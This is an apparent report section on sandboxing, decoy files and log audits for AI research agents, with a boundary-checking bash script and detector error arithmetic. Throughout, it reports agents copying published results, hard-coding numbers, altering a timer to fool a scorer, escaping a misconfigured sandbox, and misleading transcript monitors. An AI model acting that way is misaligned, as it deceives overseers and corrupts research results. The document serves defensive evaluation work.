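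The laboratory would leave out this option for twenty independent reproductions. The collector could still gather findings but would hold them until every agent had submitted its final table. If one agent discovered a serious error in the dataset, the researchers could correct the file and restart all twenty runs. If that agent instead warned only some of the others, the laboratory would be comparing results from different data.

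## Testing the boundary before a run and auditing the logs afterwards

A configuration mistake in a sandbox can go unnoticed until an agent uses it. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The prompts told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

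A laboratory can catch many such mistakes by testing the sandbox immediately before each run. Afterwards, it can search the run's logs for any answers the agent accessed anyway.

### Checking the boundary from inside

The test has to run inside the sandbox, with the same account and options as the agent's shell. It tries everything the policy forbids: listing and reading each path in the inventory of answers, writing to read-only files, and connecting to the network. This illustrative script does so for a few of the paths on the laboratory's server:

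```bash
# check.sh: run inside the sandbox before the agent starts
bad=0
report() { echo "$1"; bad=1; }

# Forbidden directories and files
for d in /srv/runs/07 /srv/paper /srv/eval /home/lab; do
  ls "$d" >/dev/null 2>&1 && report "can list $d"
done
for f in /srv/runs/07/results.csv /srv/eval/reference.csv; do
  head -c 1 "$f" >/dev/null 2>&1 && report "can read $f"
done

# Files the agent may read but not change
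for f in /srv/data/survey.csv /work/task.md /work/methods.md; do
  head -c 1 "$f" >/dev/null 2>&1 || report "cannot read $f"
  ( : >> "$f" ) 2>/dev/null && report "can write $f"
done

# The internet
timeout 5 bash -c ': > /dev/tcp/1.1.1.1/443' 2>/dev/null &&
  report "can reach the internet"

exit "$bad"
```

The harness would run the script with `"${sandbox[@]}" bash -s < check.sh` and start the agent only if the script reported no problems. The write test opens each file without changing its contents, so it does no harm if the sandbox allows writing. The network test uses a numeric address because looking up a name can fail even when the connection works. A full version would also try the laboratory's other machines, since a firewall may block the internet but not the internal network.

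Someone should also run the script once outside the sandbox, as `lab`, where it should be able to open every forbidden path. If it can't, the paths may be misspelled or out of date, and a clean result inside the sandbox wouldn't show that the sandbox blocks access.

Some routes to earlier results need separate checks. `ps aux` should list only the sandbox's own programs, and `git log --all` should show no commits from earlier runs. The harness's file tool should fail on the same paths as the shell.

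Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks organisations that run its cybersecurity tests to verify the sandbox before every evaluation and to have the model look for weaknesses, first by studying the configuration and then by trying to escape. People should supervise this search closely and run it without an internet connection, ideally inside a second sandbox. The model should stop and report if it gets out. A script tests only the routes somebody thought to list, so it is useful to have the model try as well. For ordinary research tasks, doing this once for each new configuration is probably enough.

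Two of Anthropic's other recommendations apply to copying. Testers should confirm that the task can be solved, because agents often look for another way to finish when it can't. They should also phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims about the environment, because if a claim turns out to be false, the agent has no rule to follow.

### Planting marked files

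A marked file is a decoy that contains a unique string and is placed where no legitimate run would need to read. On the illustrative server, the laboratory could put one in each forbidden directory and one in the shared `/tmp`, each with a different string. A file called `results_final.csv`, for example, might hold a plausible but wrong table with the string in a column heading.

Before the run, a search for the strings across the whole sandbox should find nothing. The search can expose mistakes that the script above would miss. For example, if someone mounted `/srv/runs` under the name `/mnt/archive`, a test of `/srv/runs` would pass, but the search would find the marked file.

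During the run, the harness can search each command's output for the strings and stop the run before the text reaches the model. Afterwards, a wrong value from the decoy in the agent's final table would show where the table came from, even if no log recorded the read.

Liu and colleagues used a similar method in the tests that compared tool limits with resource limits. Each task included plausible files or records outside the permitted scope, so the researchers could measure directly when an agent chose the wrong one. They recorded tool calls and resource access through channels that the agents couldn't manipulate, instead of relying on the agents' reports.

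If an agent opens a marked decoy file, the boundary has failed, but the agent may not have meant to cheat, because a broad `grep -r` opens every file it can reach. An unopened decoy is only weak evidence that the boundary held, since the agent could have opened the file with the real answer instead. Decoys should stay outside the workspace, where an honest agent could mistake one for data and ruin its analysis.

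### How Kohler and colleagues audited their reproductions

The reproduction study by Kohler and colleagues relied heavily on auditing because the original papers and code were on the same machine as the agents. The researchers removed the published results from the agents' materials after agents in early versions copied them.

A language model read each of the 48 papers and wrote a description of its methods, under instructions to leave out numerical results and conclusions. The researchers checked the table descriptions for numerals. Another step extracted the published tables and blanked every value, including the stars that mark statistical significance. The agent then wrote a Python script to fill in each blank table.

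A program then compared each cell with the original. It gave an A to values within 2%, an E to values with the wrong sign or an error above 60%, and an F to missing values.

To find out whether the agents had left their workspaces or looked up the paper online, the researchers did the following:

1. A program extracted every absolute file path and web address from the logs. It sorted the paths into permitted ones, in the workspace or the dataset, and forbidden ones. It also flagged commands that download files, such as `curl`.
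2. A language model, GPT-5.4-mini, read the logs and workspace files. It looked for agents that had fetched results, opened the paper or read the original code, and rated the severity of each case.
3. The researchers inspected the severe cases by hand and reran those in which they found a breach.
4. GPT-5.4-mini also read the finished scripts and looked for numbers presented as statistical results that no calculation from the data had produced.

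The path scan is deterministic, but it covers only absolute paths, so it misses a command such as `cat ../../paper.pdf`. The model could detect that command, but it flagged too many runs, even though it was told that workspace files were permitted and that a wrong result was not a breach.

The check for hard-coded numbers can reveal copying that left no trace in the logs. If an agent instead adjusts its analysis until the results match the published table, only a record of what it read would expose that.

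The hard-coding check classified 293 runs as clean, and their average grade was 3.03, or about a C. The other 42 runs averaged 2.55, between a C and a D. Their lower average doesn't rule out that hard-coding inflated the results. Agents may hard-code numbers mostly when an honest analysis has failed, so the 42 runs may have involved harder papers or weaker agents. If those runs would have averaged 2.0 without hard-coding, then hard-coding raised their average by about half a grade, even though it remained below that of the clean runs.

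Kohler and colleagues call the comparison descriptive and acknowledge that it doesn't establish whether hard-coding affected individual outcomes. It also doesn't separate agents that read the answers from those that didn't, because a hard-coded number may be invented rather than copied. Invented numbers would tend to lower the grade.

A better test would run the same agent on the same paper with and without access to the answer. The researchers came closer to this when testing for answers remembered from training, by comparing papers published before and after the models' knowledge cutoff. On their ten papers from the *Economic Journal*, grades were slightly higher for the later papers, but the difference was not statistically significant. This is mildly reassuring, although ten papers are too few to rule out a moderate effect.

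### Why most flagged runs may be honest

An accurate detector can still produce mostly false alarms if breaches are rare. Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 runs, of which 20 contain a breach. Its detector catches 95% of breaches (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 5% of honest runs (its false-alarm rate). The results would be:

- 20 × 0.95 = 19 real breaches flagged, and one missed
- 980 × 0.05 = 49 honest runs flagged
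- 19 + 49 = 68 flagged runs in total

Only 19 of the 68 flagged runs, or 28%, would contain a breach. In general, if *b* is the share of runs with a breach, *s* the sensitivity and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of flagged runs with a real breach is:

*sb* / (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

Changing the assumptions makes a large difference:

| Breaches in 1,000 runs | Sensitivity | False-alarm rate | Runs flagged | Share that are real |
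|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 95% | 5% | 68 | 28% |
| 20 | 95% | 1% | 29 | 66% |
| 200 | 95% | 5% | 230 | 83% |

The laboratory should therefore read the transcript of each flagged run before deciding whether to discard it. If it discarded all 68 automatically, it would lose 49 honest runs. These could easily be the ones on the most difficult tasks, where agents search more widely and produce more unusual transcripts.

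Reading 68 transcripts is still far less work than reading 1,000. Spot checks of the other 932 are also worthwhile, but they mainly reveal whether the detector is missing many breaches, since a random sample of 50 would have only about a 5% chance of including the one missed breach.

### How well language models detect cheating

Estimating realistic error rates for this arithmetic requires transcripts whose correct classification is already known. METR published such a collection, MALT, with 10,919 transcripts of 21 models working on software and research tasks. Reviewers checked 2,690 of them by hand. MALT includes 103 examples of models that tried to get around a task's rules without being asked to.

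METR used several language models as monitors to score the transcripts. With the threshold set to allow 5% false alarms, which METR thought its staff could handle during an evaluation, the best monitors caught 87% of reward hacking. At those rates, a monitor in the example of 1,000 runs would flag about 66 runs, 17 of them with real breaches, and miss three breaches.

The monitors also missed some obvious cases. In one, an agent that was supposed to speed up a program instead altered the clock so that the scoring program would measure a thousandth of the real time. The monitor gave the run a suspicion score of zero and wrote that the agent had not tampered with any timers.

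Reward hacking in MALT includes much more than copying, so the 87% detection rate may not apply to an agent that opens an old results file. METR also warns that the proportions in MALT don't show how common such behaviour is, because researchers found many examples by searching for suspicious words and unusual scores. So a laboratory can't take its value of *b* from this dataset.

A newer comparison shows that long agent transcripts remain difficult to classify. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) combined eleven public datasets and tested six models as detectors on a selection of examples from six of those datasets. The best model classified more than 93% of the examples correctly, but four of the strongest were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate on MALT and TRACE, the two datasets in which agents use tools over many steps, than on the others. The datasets differ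 in several ways, so tool use may not be the only reason. The tests also left out transcripts longer than 32,000 tokens, a length that many research runs would exceed.

The false alarm rate depends heavily on the detector. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite wrongly flagged 2.2% of clean examples, Qwen 3.5 Flash flagged 3.5%, and GPT-5 Nano flagged 35.3%. At GPT-5 Nano's rate, the laboratory with 1,000 runs would have about 346 false alarms to review.

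Honest failures are especially hard to tell apart from cheating. In *Hacking or Just Failing?*, Kezendirane (2026) had a small Llama model match orders with delivery records. The model could raise its score honestly, or cheat by removing difficult orders from the list or marking unfinished ones as complete. Of 60 runs, 14 contained one of these exploits and 35 were honest failures.

| Detector | Exploits caught, of 14 | Honest failures flagged, of 35 |
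|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, broad definition of cheating | 4 | 0 |
| Llama 8B, strict checklist | 13 | 20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, broad definition | 9 | 1 |
| Two fixed rules | 14 | 1 |

The fixed rules had an advantage because Kezendirane used the same two definitions to label the runs. But they cover only known exploits, so Kezendirane added a new exploit, in which the agent raised its score by completing orders that were not part of the task. Gemini usually described the agent's actions correctly but didn't count them as cheating in any of the first 5 examples or the 25 that followed. The Llama model flagged all 25 later examples, but its explanations described actions that had never happened.

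A laboratory can use the same combination to detect copying. A program with a fixed rule can be more reliable than a language model at checking whether the agent opened a file outside its permitted list. A model or a person can then judge whether the file contained an answer and whether the agent used it.

Different checks also tend to catch different runs. In *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (2026), agents wrote programs to solve SAT, a type of logic problem. A check of the transcripts and a check of the code each flagged four runs, but they overlapped on only one, so either check alone would have missed three of the seven flagged runs.

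A transcript can also mislead the model that reviews it. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's reasoning and found that they would have missed the most serious of its four incidents. The model had reasoned that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitors accepted this. *Feyospace-v1* (2026) sensibly instructs the reviewer to treat every command, file path and piece of reasoning in the transcript only as evidence. The reviewer may not follow any instruction in the transcript, open any other file or use the network.

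Another option may be to withhold the agent's reasoning from the reviewer. METR found that this made little difference to detecting reward hacking, although it had few suitable transcripts. The reviewer could judge the commands and file records first, then read the agent's explanation.

The reviewer should also identify the exact command behind each suspicion, so that a person can check it quickly. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) introduces HackBench, a benchmark that tests this ability, and reports that current models are not yet good enough at it.

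### What the logs leave out

No detector can find a breach that the logs don't contain. The most important gap is code that the agent writes and then runs. Suppose an agent creates `analysis.py` and runs it with `python analysis.py`. The harness records that command, but the script may contain lines such as these:

```python
folder = "/srv/" + "runs/"
old = open(folder + "07/results.csv").read()
```

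A search of the log for `/srv/runs/07` would find nothing, because the full path exists only while the script is running. The agent might also delete or rewrite the script before the run ends. The audit of RSI-Opt had the same gap.

Logs may also be incomplete because a harness often shortens long output before saving it. Kohler and colleagues worked partly from shortened logs. If a `grep` command prints 3,000 lines and the log keeps the first 200, the answer may be in the missing lines. The agent could have seen those lines only if the harness shortened the output after sending it to the model.

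Recording file access at the operating system level fills most of the gaps that scripts leave in the logs. Linux's auditing feature can record requests by any program to open files. For the script above, it could record the path, the time, the process and whether the request succeeded.

Atinafu and Cohen show how useful such records can be, although they collected theirs inside the Python process. Their system recorded which script read or wrote each file and whether the file belonged to the training or test data. It also recorded the access attempts it refused. In 960 control runs where the agent changed nothing, the system raised no false alarms.

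System-level records show that a program opened a file, but not which lines the agent saw or whether it used them. Even a short Python program opens many library files, so the laboratory has to filter the records by directory. The same directory may have different paths inside and outside the sandbox, such as `/work` and `/srv/runs/21`. Files reached through a remote service appear only in that service's logs.

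*Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* recommends keeping the full command or request for each action, the paths or web addresses it touched, the time where available, and a pointer to the raw log. The record should also include hashes of the files the agent produced and the messages it received from the evaluator. The laboratory should store all of this outside the sandbox, where the agent can't change it.

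Some runs will still lack the necessary evidence, and a run with no usable log should not count as clean. *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (2026) treats automatic flags only as leads for a person to confirm, and marks a case "unknown" when evidence is missing. Kohler and colleagues' reviewer likewise had a separate category for runs with missing or shortened logs.

### What to do after a breach

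The laboratory should write down its rule for breaches before the first run, so that nobody chooses a treatment after seeing how it affects the result. For a study that needs independent answers, a reasonable rule has these steps:

1. **Save the evidence and close the route.** Keep the workspace, logs and sandbox configuration as they were.
2. **Search every run that had the same access.** The run that exposed the problem may not be the only one affected.
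3. **Classify each run.** Separate confirmed reads of an answer, blocked attempts, unknown cases and clean runs. A blocked attempt is worth reporting, but the agent learned nothing from the file, so the result can stand.
4. **Exclude confirmed breaches from the main result.** This applies even if the agent might have found the answer unaided, because the run is no longer independent.
5. **Rerun them in a repaired sandbox.** Audit the new runs in the same way.
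6. **Trace their descendants.** Find every later run that used the affected run's code, notes or findings, and treat it as affected too.
7. **Report the results with and without the affected runs.** Include the number of unknown cases.

A log audit can miss incidents if it leaves out relevant runs, as happened in Anthropic's own investigation. Its first search covered about 141,000 transcripts but left out a set of runs that also had internet access, and one of these contained the fourth incident. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, used a simple scan to select the 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and had Claude review those. The review found no further cases of similar severity.

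People can also make mistakes when they review flags. Anthropic found that its staff had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms. Having a second person review dismissed flags, at least for runs that affect the main conclusion, would reduce this risk.

A laboratory should choose which runs to inspect without regard to their scores. Runs with unusually high scores are a good place to look for cheating, but inspecting only those will remove some lucky results and keep all the unlucky ones, which makes the average too low.

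Excluding the runs in which an agent copied can inflate the success rate of a study that covers many tasks. Agents tend to copy on tasks they find hard, so the remaining tasks are easier. Suppose a laboratory runs an agent once on each of 100 papers. The agent reads the answer in 10 runs, all of which match the published result, and 72 of the 90 clean runs also match. When the laboratory repeats the 10 affected runs in a repaired sandbox, 2 match. The match rate is 80% if the laboratory excludes the affected runs and 74% if it replaces them with the repeats.

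| Treatment | Matching results |
|---|---|
| Keep every run | 82 of 100 (82%) |
| Exclude the affected runs | 72 of 90 (80%) |
| Replace them with clean reruns | 74 of 100 (74%) |

In this illustration, the results with and without the affected runs are similar and both too high, so the reruns matter more than excluding those runs.

A single rerun can mislead because agents vary from one attempt to the next. Kohler and colleagues ran two agents three times on each of 20 papers. Most tables kept roughly the same grade, but in 25–32% of comparisons between repeated estimates of a coefficient, the two estimates differed by more than 1.96 of the original standard errors. If one clean rerun gives a different coefficient from the affected run, the difference may be due to chance. Several reruns would give a better idea of how much the breach contributed.

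*The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* followed most of this procedure. It reviewed every flagged run by hand, spot-checked others, and invalidated and reran seven. It then audited the reruns, found no problems, and used only clean runs in its results.

Tracing descendants is harder, and it depends on the record of which run read which findings. If that record is incomplete, the laboratory may have to mark as unknown every run that started after the affected run shared its findings.

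Sometimes a breach barely changes the average, as in *Build-and-Find*. Readers can check this if the laboratory reports the average both with and without the affected runs. But if the laboratory wanted to show that the agent in run 21 reached the results in the published table independently, and the agent opened that table, the laboratory has to repeat the run.

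## Weighing research usefulness against containment

Limiting what an agent can read makes its results easier to trust, but it can make the agent less useful. The agent may lack a file it needs, repeat finished work or stop to ask for permission. Researchers have measured some of these problems well and others hardly at all.

### Missing files and failed installs

Most of the evidence on missing files comes from users' complaints. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues collected 290 public reports of file misuse by 13 agent programs. The reports mainly concern damage, but they also show that agents have good reasons to leave the project directory. Package managers write to shared directories, and users often work in several directories at once. Some sandboxes stopped agents from running tests or using a graphics processor. Gemini CLI blocked all access outside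 the project, so agents couldn't install packages, which led users to turn off the protection altogether.

Complaints don't measure how often this happens, but the same researchers also ran 112 tasks that each required one file operation, such as reading or copying. On paths outside the project, Gemini CLI succeeded 55% of the time, while Claude Code, Codex and Copilot each succeeded at least 97%. Gemini CLI's policy caused most of its failures, although it also used a different model from the others.

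Nobody seems to have measured how much worse an agent does at research when it can't read a library's source code or find a dataset. Two of RSI-Opt's restricted meta-agents searched for image datasets without success, but the study doesn't report whether this affected their results. A laboratory can avoid much of this difficulty by providing the software and data in advance. That takes continuing work, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance" because somebody has to configure each new capability.

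### What agents gain from earlier work

An early experiment suggests that agents benefit from reading their own previous papers. Schmidgall and Moor (2025), in *AgentRxiv*, had a group of agents write 40 papers on how to prompt a small model, GPT-4o mini, to solve more problems from a set of 500 in mathematics. The model solved 70.2% with an ordinary prompt. When the agents reviewed five of their earlier papers before writing each new one, their best method reached 78.2%. When they could use a public preprint server but not their earlier papers, accuracy levelled off at 73.4% and 73.8%.

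The agents chose their best methods on the same 500 problems used to score them, so all these scores are probably a little high. But the best method also helped on three other sets of questions, by 2.5 to 7.7 percentage points.

Sharing between groups added less. Three groups that could read one another's papers averaged 78.7%, while three more runs of a single group averaged 77.4%. The three groups cost about $280 in total, compared with $92 for the original single run, and they sometimes duplicated experiments.

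The shared papers were also unreliable. Some reported invented results, and an automatic repair tool sometimes deleted the core of an experiment to remove an error. Schmidgall and Moor had people check the code and output behind each accuracy figure. A laboratory that shares papers without such checks would give later agents false results to build on.

*AutoScientists* (Gao, Fang and Zitnik, 2026) supports sharing, though the benefit varied greatly between tasks. It compared a team of agents that shared results and commented on one another's proposals with agents that worked alone on the same experimental budget. The team did better on all four tasks. The difference was small in a drug-safety task (0.867 against 0.853) and large in a task on communication between cells (0.924 against 0.435).

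On two of the tasks, agents that kept the shared record but couldn't comment did worse than agents that had neither the record nor the ability to comment. The study reports only one score for each condition, so the difference may be due to chance.

Access to earlier results doesn't guarantee progress. In another of their tests, a single agent and a team started from the same improved program and the same list of failed ideas. The team found seven more improvements in 93 experiments, and the single agent found none in 100.

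Sharing also doesn't reliably prevent duplicated work. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) describes four agents that shared notes and results while rewriting a software library in assembly code. Within 13 minutes, two of them each built the same two features. In one case, one agent had announced its plan in the notes, but the other hadn't reread them.

A long history can even hold agents back. *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (Tan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that agents made smaller and smaller changes as their records of past attempts grew. On a programming-contest problem, the researchers either let teams that had stopped improving continue or restarted them with only their best program. The continuing teams improved by 1.4%, while the restarted teams improved by 9.2% at about 60% of the cost. The experiment had only three repeats, and the gain after restarting varied widely.

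Across four tasks, teams that shared programs and restarted periodically beat isolated agents by 10% on average. That comparison combines the effects of sharing and restarting. Before the first restart, sharing alone had put the team 13% ahead on one task and slightly behind on another.

For open-ended research, a laboratory may lose little by giving agents the best earlier program instead of every old directory. It can also provide facts that apply to the whole project, such as how the dataset codes missing values. *Recovering Wasted Compute in Autoresearch Agents* (2026) recommends a shared memory for such facts, so that agents don't work them out again on every branch. Forage V2's shared lessons, which cut a weaker model's costs by 45%, included some facts of this kind. In an independent reproduction, the laboratory can put these facts in every agent's instructions.

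### Approval prompts

A sandbox can reduce interruptions because the agent no longer has to ask permission for commands that stay inside the boundary. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in the company's internal use. It doesn't describe the tasks or the number of users, so other laboratories may see a different reduction.

Removing most of these prompts reduces safety only slightly, because people are poor at reviewing them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among ordinary requests. Only 13.6% rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Claude Code's auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

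Anthropic sells the product it tested, but the testers' poor performance is believable because users approve 97% of prompts in normal use. The 89% figure doesn't apply to copying, because auto mode mainly guards against damage and may treat a command that prints an old results table as harmless.

### Staged writes and gradual permissions

Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a filesystem for Linux that tries to protect files without blocking ordinary work. It treats reading and writing differently:

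- **Writes are provisional.** YoloFS keeps every change in a separate layer until the user accepts it. After each command, the agent sees which files changed and can return to an earlier state.
- **Reads need permission in advance.** A rule can allow a path, make it read-only, deny it, hide it completely or ask the user. The user can change these rules during the session.

The researchers tested the first feature on 11 tasks in which a routine command secretly did damage, such as a code checker that deleted source files. Claude Code with YoloFS noticed and reversed the damage in eight tasks. In the other three, it accepted the changes because they seemed to fit the task, but the user could still reject them. Without YoloFS, Claude Code avoided the damage in only one task, by asking the user first.

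Claude Code with YoloFS succeeded on 99% of the 112 routine tasks and interrupted the user 0.4 times per task, compared with 98% and 0.9 times for Claude Code alone. Codex did as well as YoloFS, with 100% success and 0.4 interruptions per task. The test program approved every request, so these figures measure how often the agents interrupted the user, not whether a person would have made good decisions.

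YoloFS requires permission before a read because a read, unlike a write, can't be undone. A laboratory could hide earlier runs and the reference answer, allow the dataset and software, and use "ask" for everything else. But "ask" pauses the program until someone replies, so an overnight run might stall. For unattended work, the laboratory should have YoloFS refuse those requests automatically and record them.

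### The computing cost of many sandboxes

Running each agent in its own sandbox can waste a lot of computing power. A sandbox typically reserves a fixed amount of processor capacity and memory for the whole run, although the agent spends much of that time waiting for its model. In *TideSand*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) calculated that processors and memory accounted for 16% to 74% of the cost of running three GPT-6 models on Terminal-Bench tasks, with the highest share for the cheapest model. In one test with full reservations, the computer used an average of only 23% of its processor capacity over six hours.

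TideSand lets sandboxes share idle capacity. It holds back the model's reply until the computer has enough capacity for the next command, and moves the memory of waiting sandboxes to disk when space runs short. The agent can't tell this delay from a slow model. TideSand completed 3.8 to 10 times as many tool calls per hour as full reservations, and its command run times were similarly accurate.

Agents that can't see one another's files can still affect one another's measurements by competing for the processor. When Li and colleagues rescored the same finished programs on a task that rewards speed, sharing the processor without TideSand's controls changed the scores by 77% on average (standard deviation 278%), compared with −4% (standard deviation 14%) under TideSand.

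An agent needs a processor and memory even when it can access every file, so these requirements don't count against file restrictions. Hiding files adds much less overhead. Bubblewrap starts almost instantly, and YoloFS added 3.5 seconds to a programming session that included building the Linux kernel. Some other controls, such as locking the evaluator, take more time.

### Isolation, broad access and audits

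Security engineers tend to argue that the infrastructure must enforce isolation. Anthropic says it has put most of its engineering effort into limiting what agents can do, because any probabilistic defence will sometimes fail. Zhong and colleagues also conclude that controls must operate below the model, since prompts can't reliably enforce them. This argument is strongest when the laboratory can identify the file that contains an earlier answer and the agent doesn't need that file. If the file is absent, the agent can't copy the answer from it, regardless of how the agent was trained or whether a reviewer is alert.

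Isolation also has weaknesses. Zhong and colleagues found that fixed policies are often too loose or too strict, and a strict policy gives no protection once a frustrated user disables it. Isolation also doesn't stop agents from exploiting a flawed score. Wen and colleagues' agents found shortcuts despite working in separate sandboxes.

Others argue that broad access is part of real research and that removing it changes what a test measures. A scientist reads the literature, looks up how a library works and asks colleagues what they have tried, so an agent that can do none of this does not work the way a scientist does. Jain accepts this argument for evaluations of how well agents use the surroundings of a real codebase, and objects only when the access changes what the score means.

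As with coding agents, this argument is much stronger for software and background material than for earlier results, which an agent needs only when its task is to build on them. When useful context can't be separated from the answer, as in a project's git history, the laboratory can run the task with and without it and report both scores, as Cursor did.

A third view is that audits can replace some restrictions. The laboratory lets agents read widely, checks the logs and discards the runs that copied. Whether this is good enough depends on how often agents copy. If *b* is the share of runs that copy and *s* is the share of those that the audit catches, the share of copied results among the runs that remain is:

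*b*(1 − *s*) / (1 − *bs*)

Suppose the audit catches 87% of copying, the rate at which METR's best monitors caught reward hacking, and a person clears every false alarm. If 10% of runs copy, about 1.4% of the remaining results are copied, which may be acceptable for an average over many tasks. If half of the runs copy, 11.5% of the remaining results are copied, and the laboratory also discards 43 or 44 of every 100 runs it paid for.

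Audits are a better replacement for limits on writing, because a system like YoloFS can undo the changes an audit flags. Wen and colleagues recommend testing discovered methods on entirely new datasets. In open-ended research, such a test can do more than either an audit or a file restriction, because it checks whether a method works regardless of how the agent came up with it.

The three views conflict less than they seem to, because they suit different files and purposes. It is reasonable to block known answers when a result has to be independent, allow most other reading, and audit whatever the restrictions can't cover.

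### Choosing settings for four purposes

The following table is a suggested starting point, not a published standard. In every case, the agent has no access to the reference answers or hidden test data.

| Purpose | Read scope | Sharing between runs | Network | Audit | Earlier results with citation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Task files and software | None | None, or approved packages only | Every run, for access to answers | No |
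| Reproduction of a known result | Original data, methods description and software | None until every run has finished | None | Every run, including how it produced each number | No |
| Open-ended discovery | Data, software, literature and reviewed findings | Yes, through a recorded channel | Approved sources | Sources of the main results, and a test on new data | Yes |
| Long programme that builds on its own runs | As for discovery, plus the best earlier program | Yes, in numbered snapshots | Approved sources | Ancestry of each result, with occasional isolated runs | Yes, always |

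"Reproduction" here means rebuilding an analysis independently, not re-running the original code. A benchmark that tests how agents use project history would need different settings, and anyone publishing its score should report them.

Agents can reuse earlier results honestly by citing them, but a run number alone gives little information. *AReaL-RSI* (2026) stores each shared finding with the observed result, its interpretation, the conditions tested, the remaining uncertainty and links to the evidence. A later agent can then judge whether the finding applies to its own experiment.

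*Agora* (Zhang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger record of this kind. Over nearly 12 days, 13 agents published 1,703 contributions to a project on building a language model from the weights of other models. Each contribution cited the earlier work it used, and the history of the best method included 145 contributions from 15 accounts.

Agents also posted 165 checks of other accounts' work and reported no failures. This is encouraging, but the checkers could see the results they were trying to confirm, so their agreement isn't fully independent. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they had no comparison group to show whether the shared record sped up discovery.

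### A long programme on the illustrative server

Suppose the laboratory has spent months improving its forecasting model, and run 60 is about to start. The last row of the table would apply as follows.

**Read scope.** The agent gets the dataset, the installed software with its source code, and a copy of the best program so far, which came from run 57. It also gets the reviewed findings. The published paper is now background reading and not the answer, so the laboratory can include it. Two lines added to the sandbox script, before the option that makes the root directory read-only, provide the paper and the findings:

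```bash
--ro-bind /srv/paper /paper
--ro-bind /srv/findings/snapshot-30 /findings
```

The evaluator and the directories of earlier runs stay absent. Those directories may contain rejected shortcuts, and the agent already has the best program.

Run 60 saves its findings for review, and later runs receive them in a new snapshot. One entry might read, "Run 52 reduced the forecast error from 8.2 to 7.9 by dropping respondents with missing income. This was tested with only one random seed and not on the newest survey."

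The script gives the agent no internet connection. The laboratory can install packages beforehand and add papers to `/srv/paper` when the agent requests them. If these requests become frequent, a proxy limited to approved sources would save time.

The agent's final message has to name the earlier work it used. The harness also records run 57 and snapshot 30 as sources, even if the agent doesn't mention them. If run 57's program had an error of 7.6 and run 60's has 7.5, run 60 gets credit only for the 0.1 reduction. The evaluator should confirm that reduction on data that neither run has used.

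Every ten runs or so, the laboratory could start a few agents with the best program but without the findings. If these agents do as well as the others, the findings may no longer be helping.

Run 60 can't show that a fresh attempt would reach the same conclusions. *CompoundingKernel* (2026), a system in which agents write faster low-level code, gives each run its own archive that other runs can't read, so experimental runs can't influence the final ones. The laboratory could isolate runs in the same way when it wants to confirm a finding independently. It would start several new runs from the original data, without run 57's program or the snapshot, and compare their results only after all had finished.
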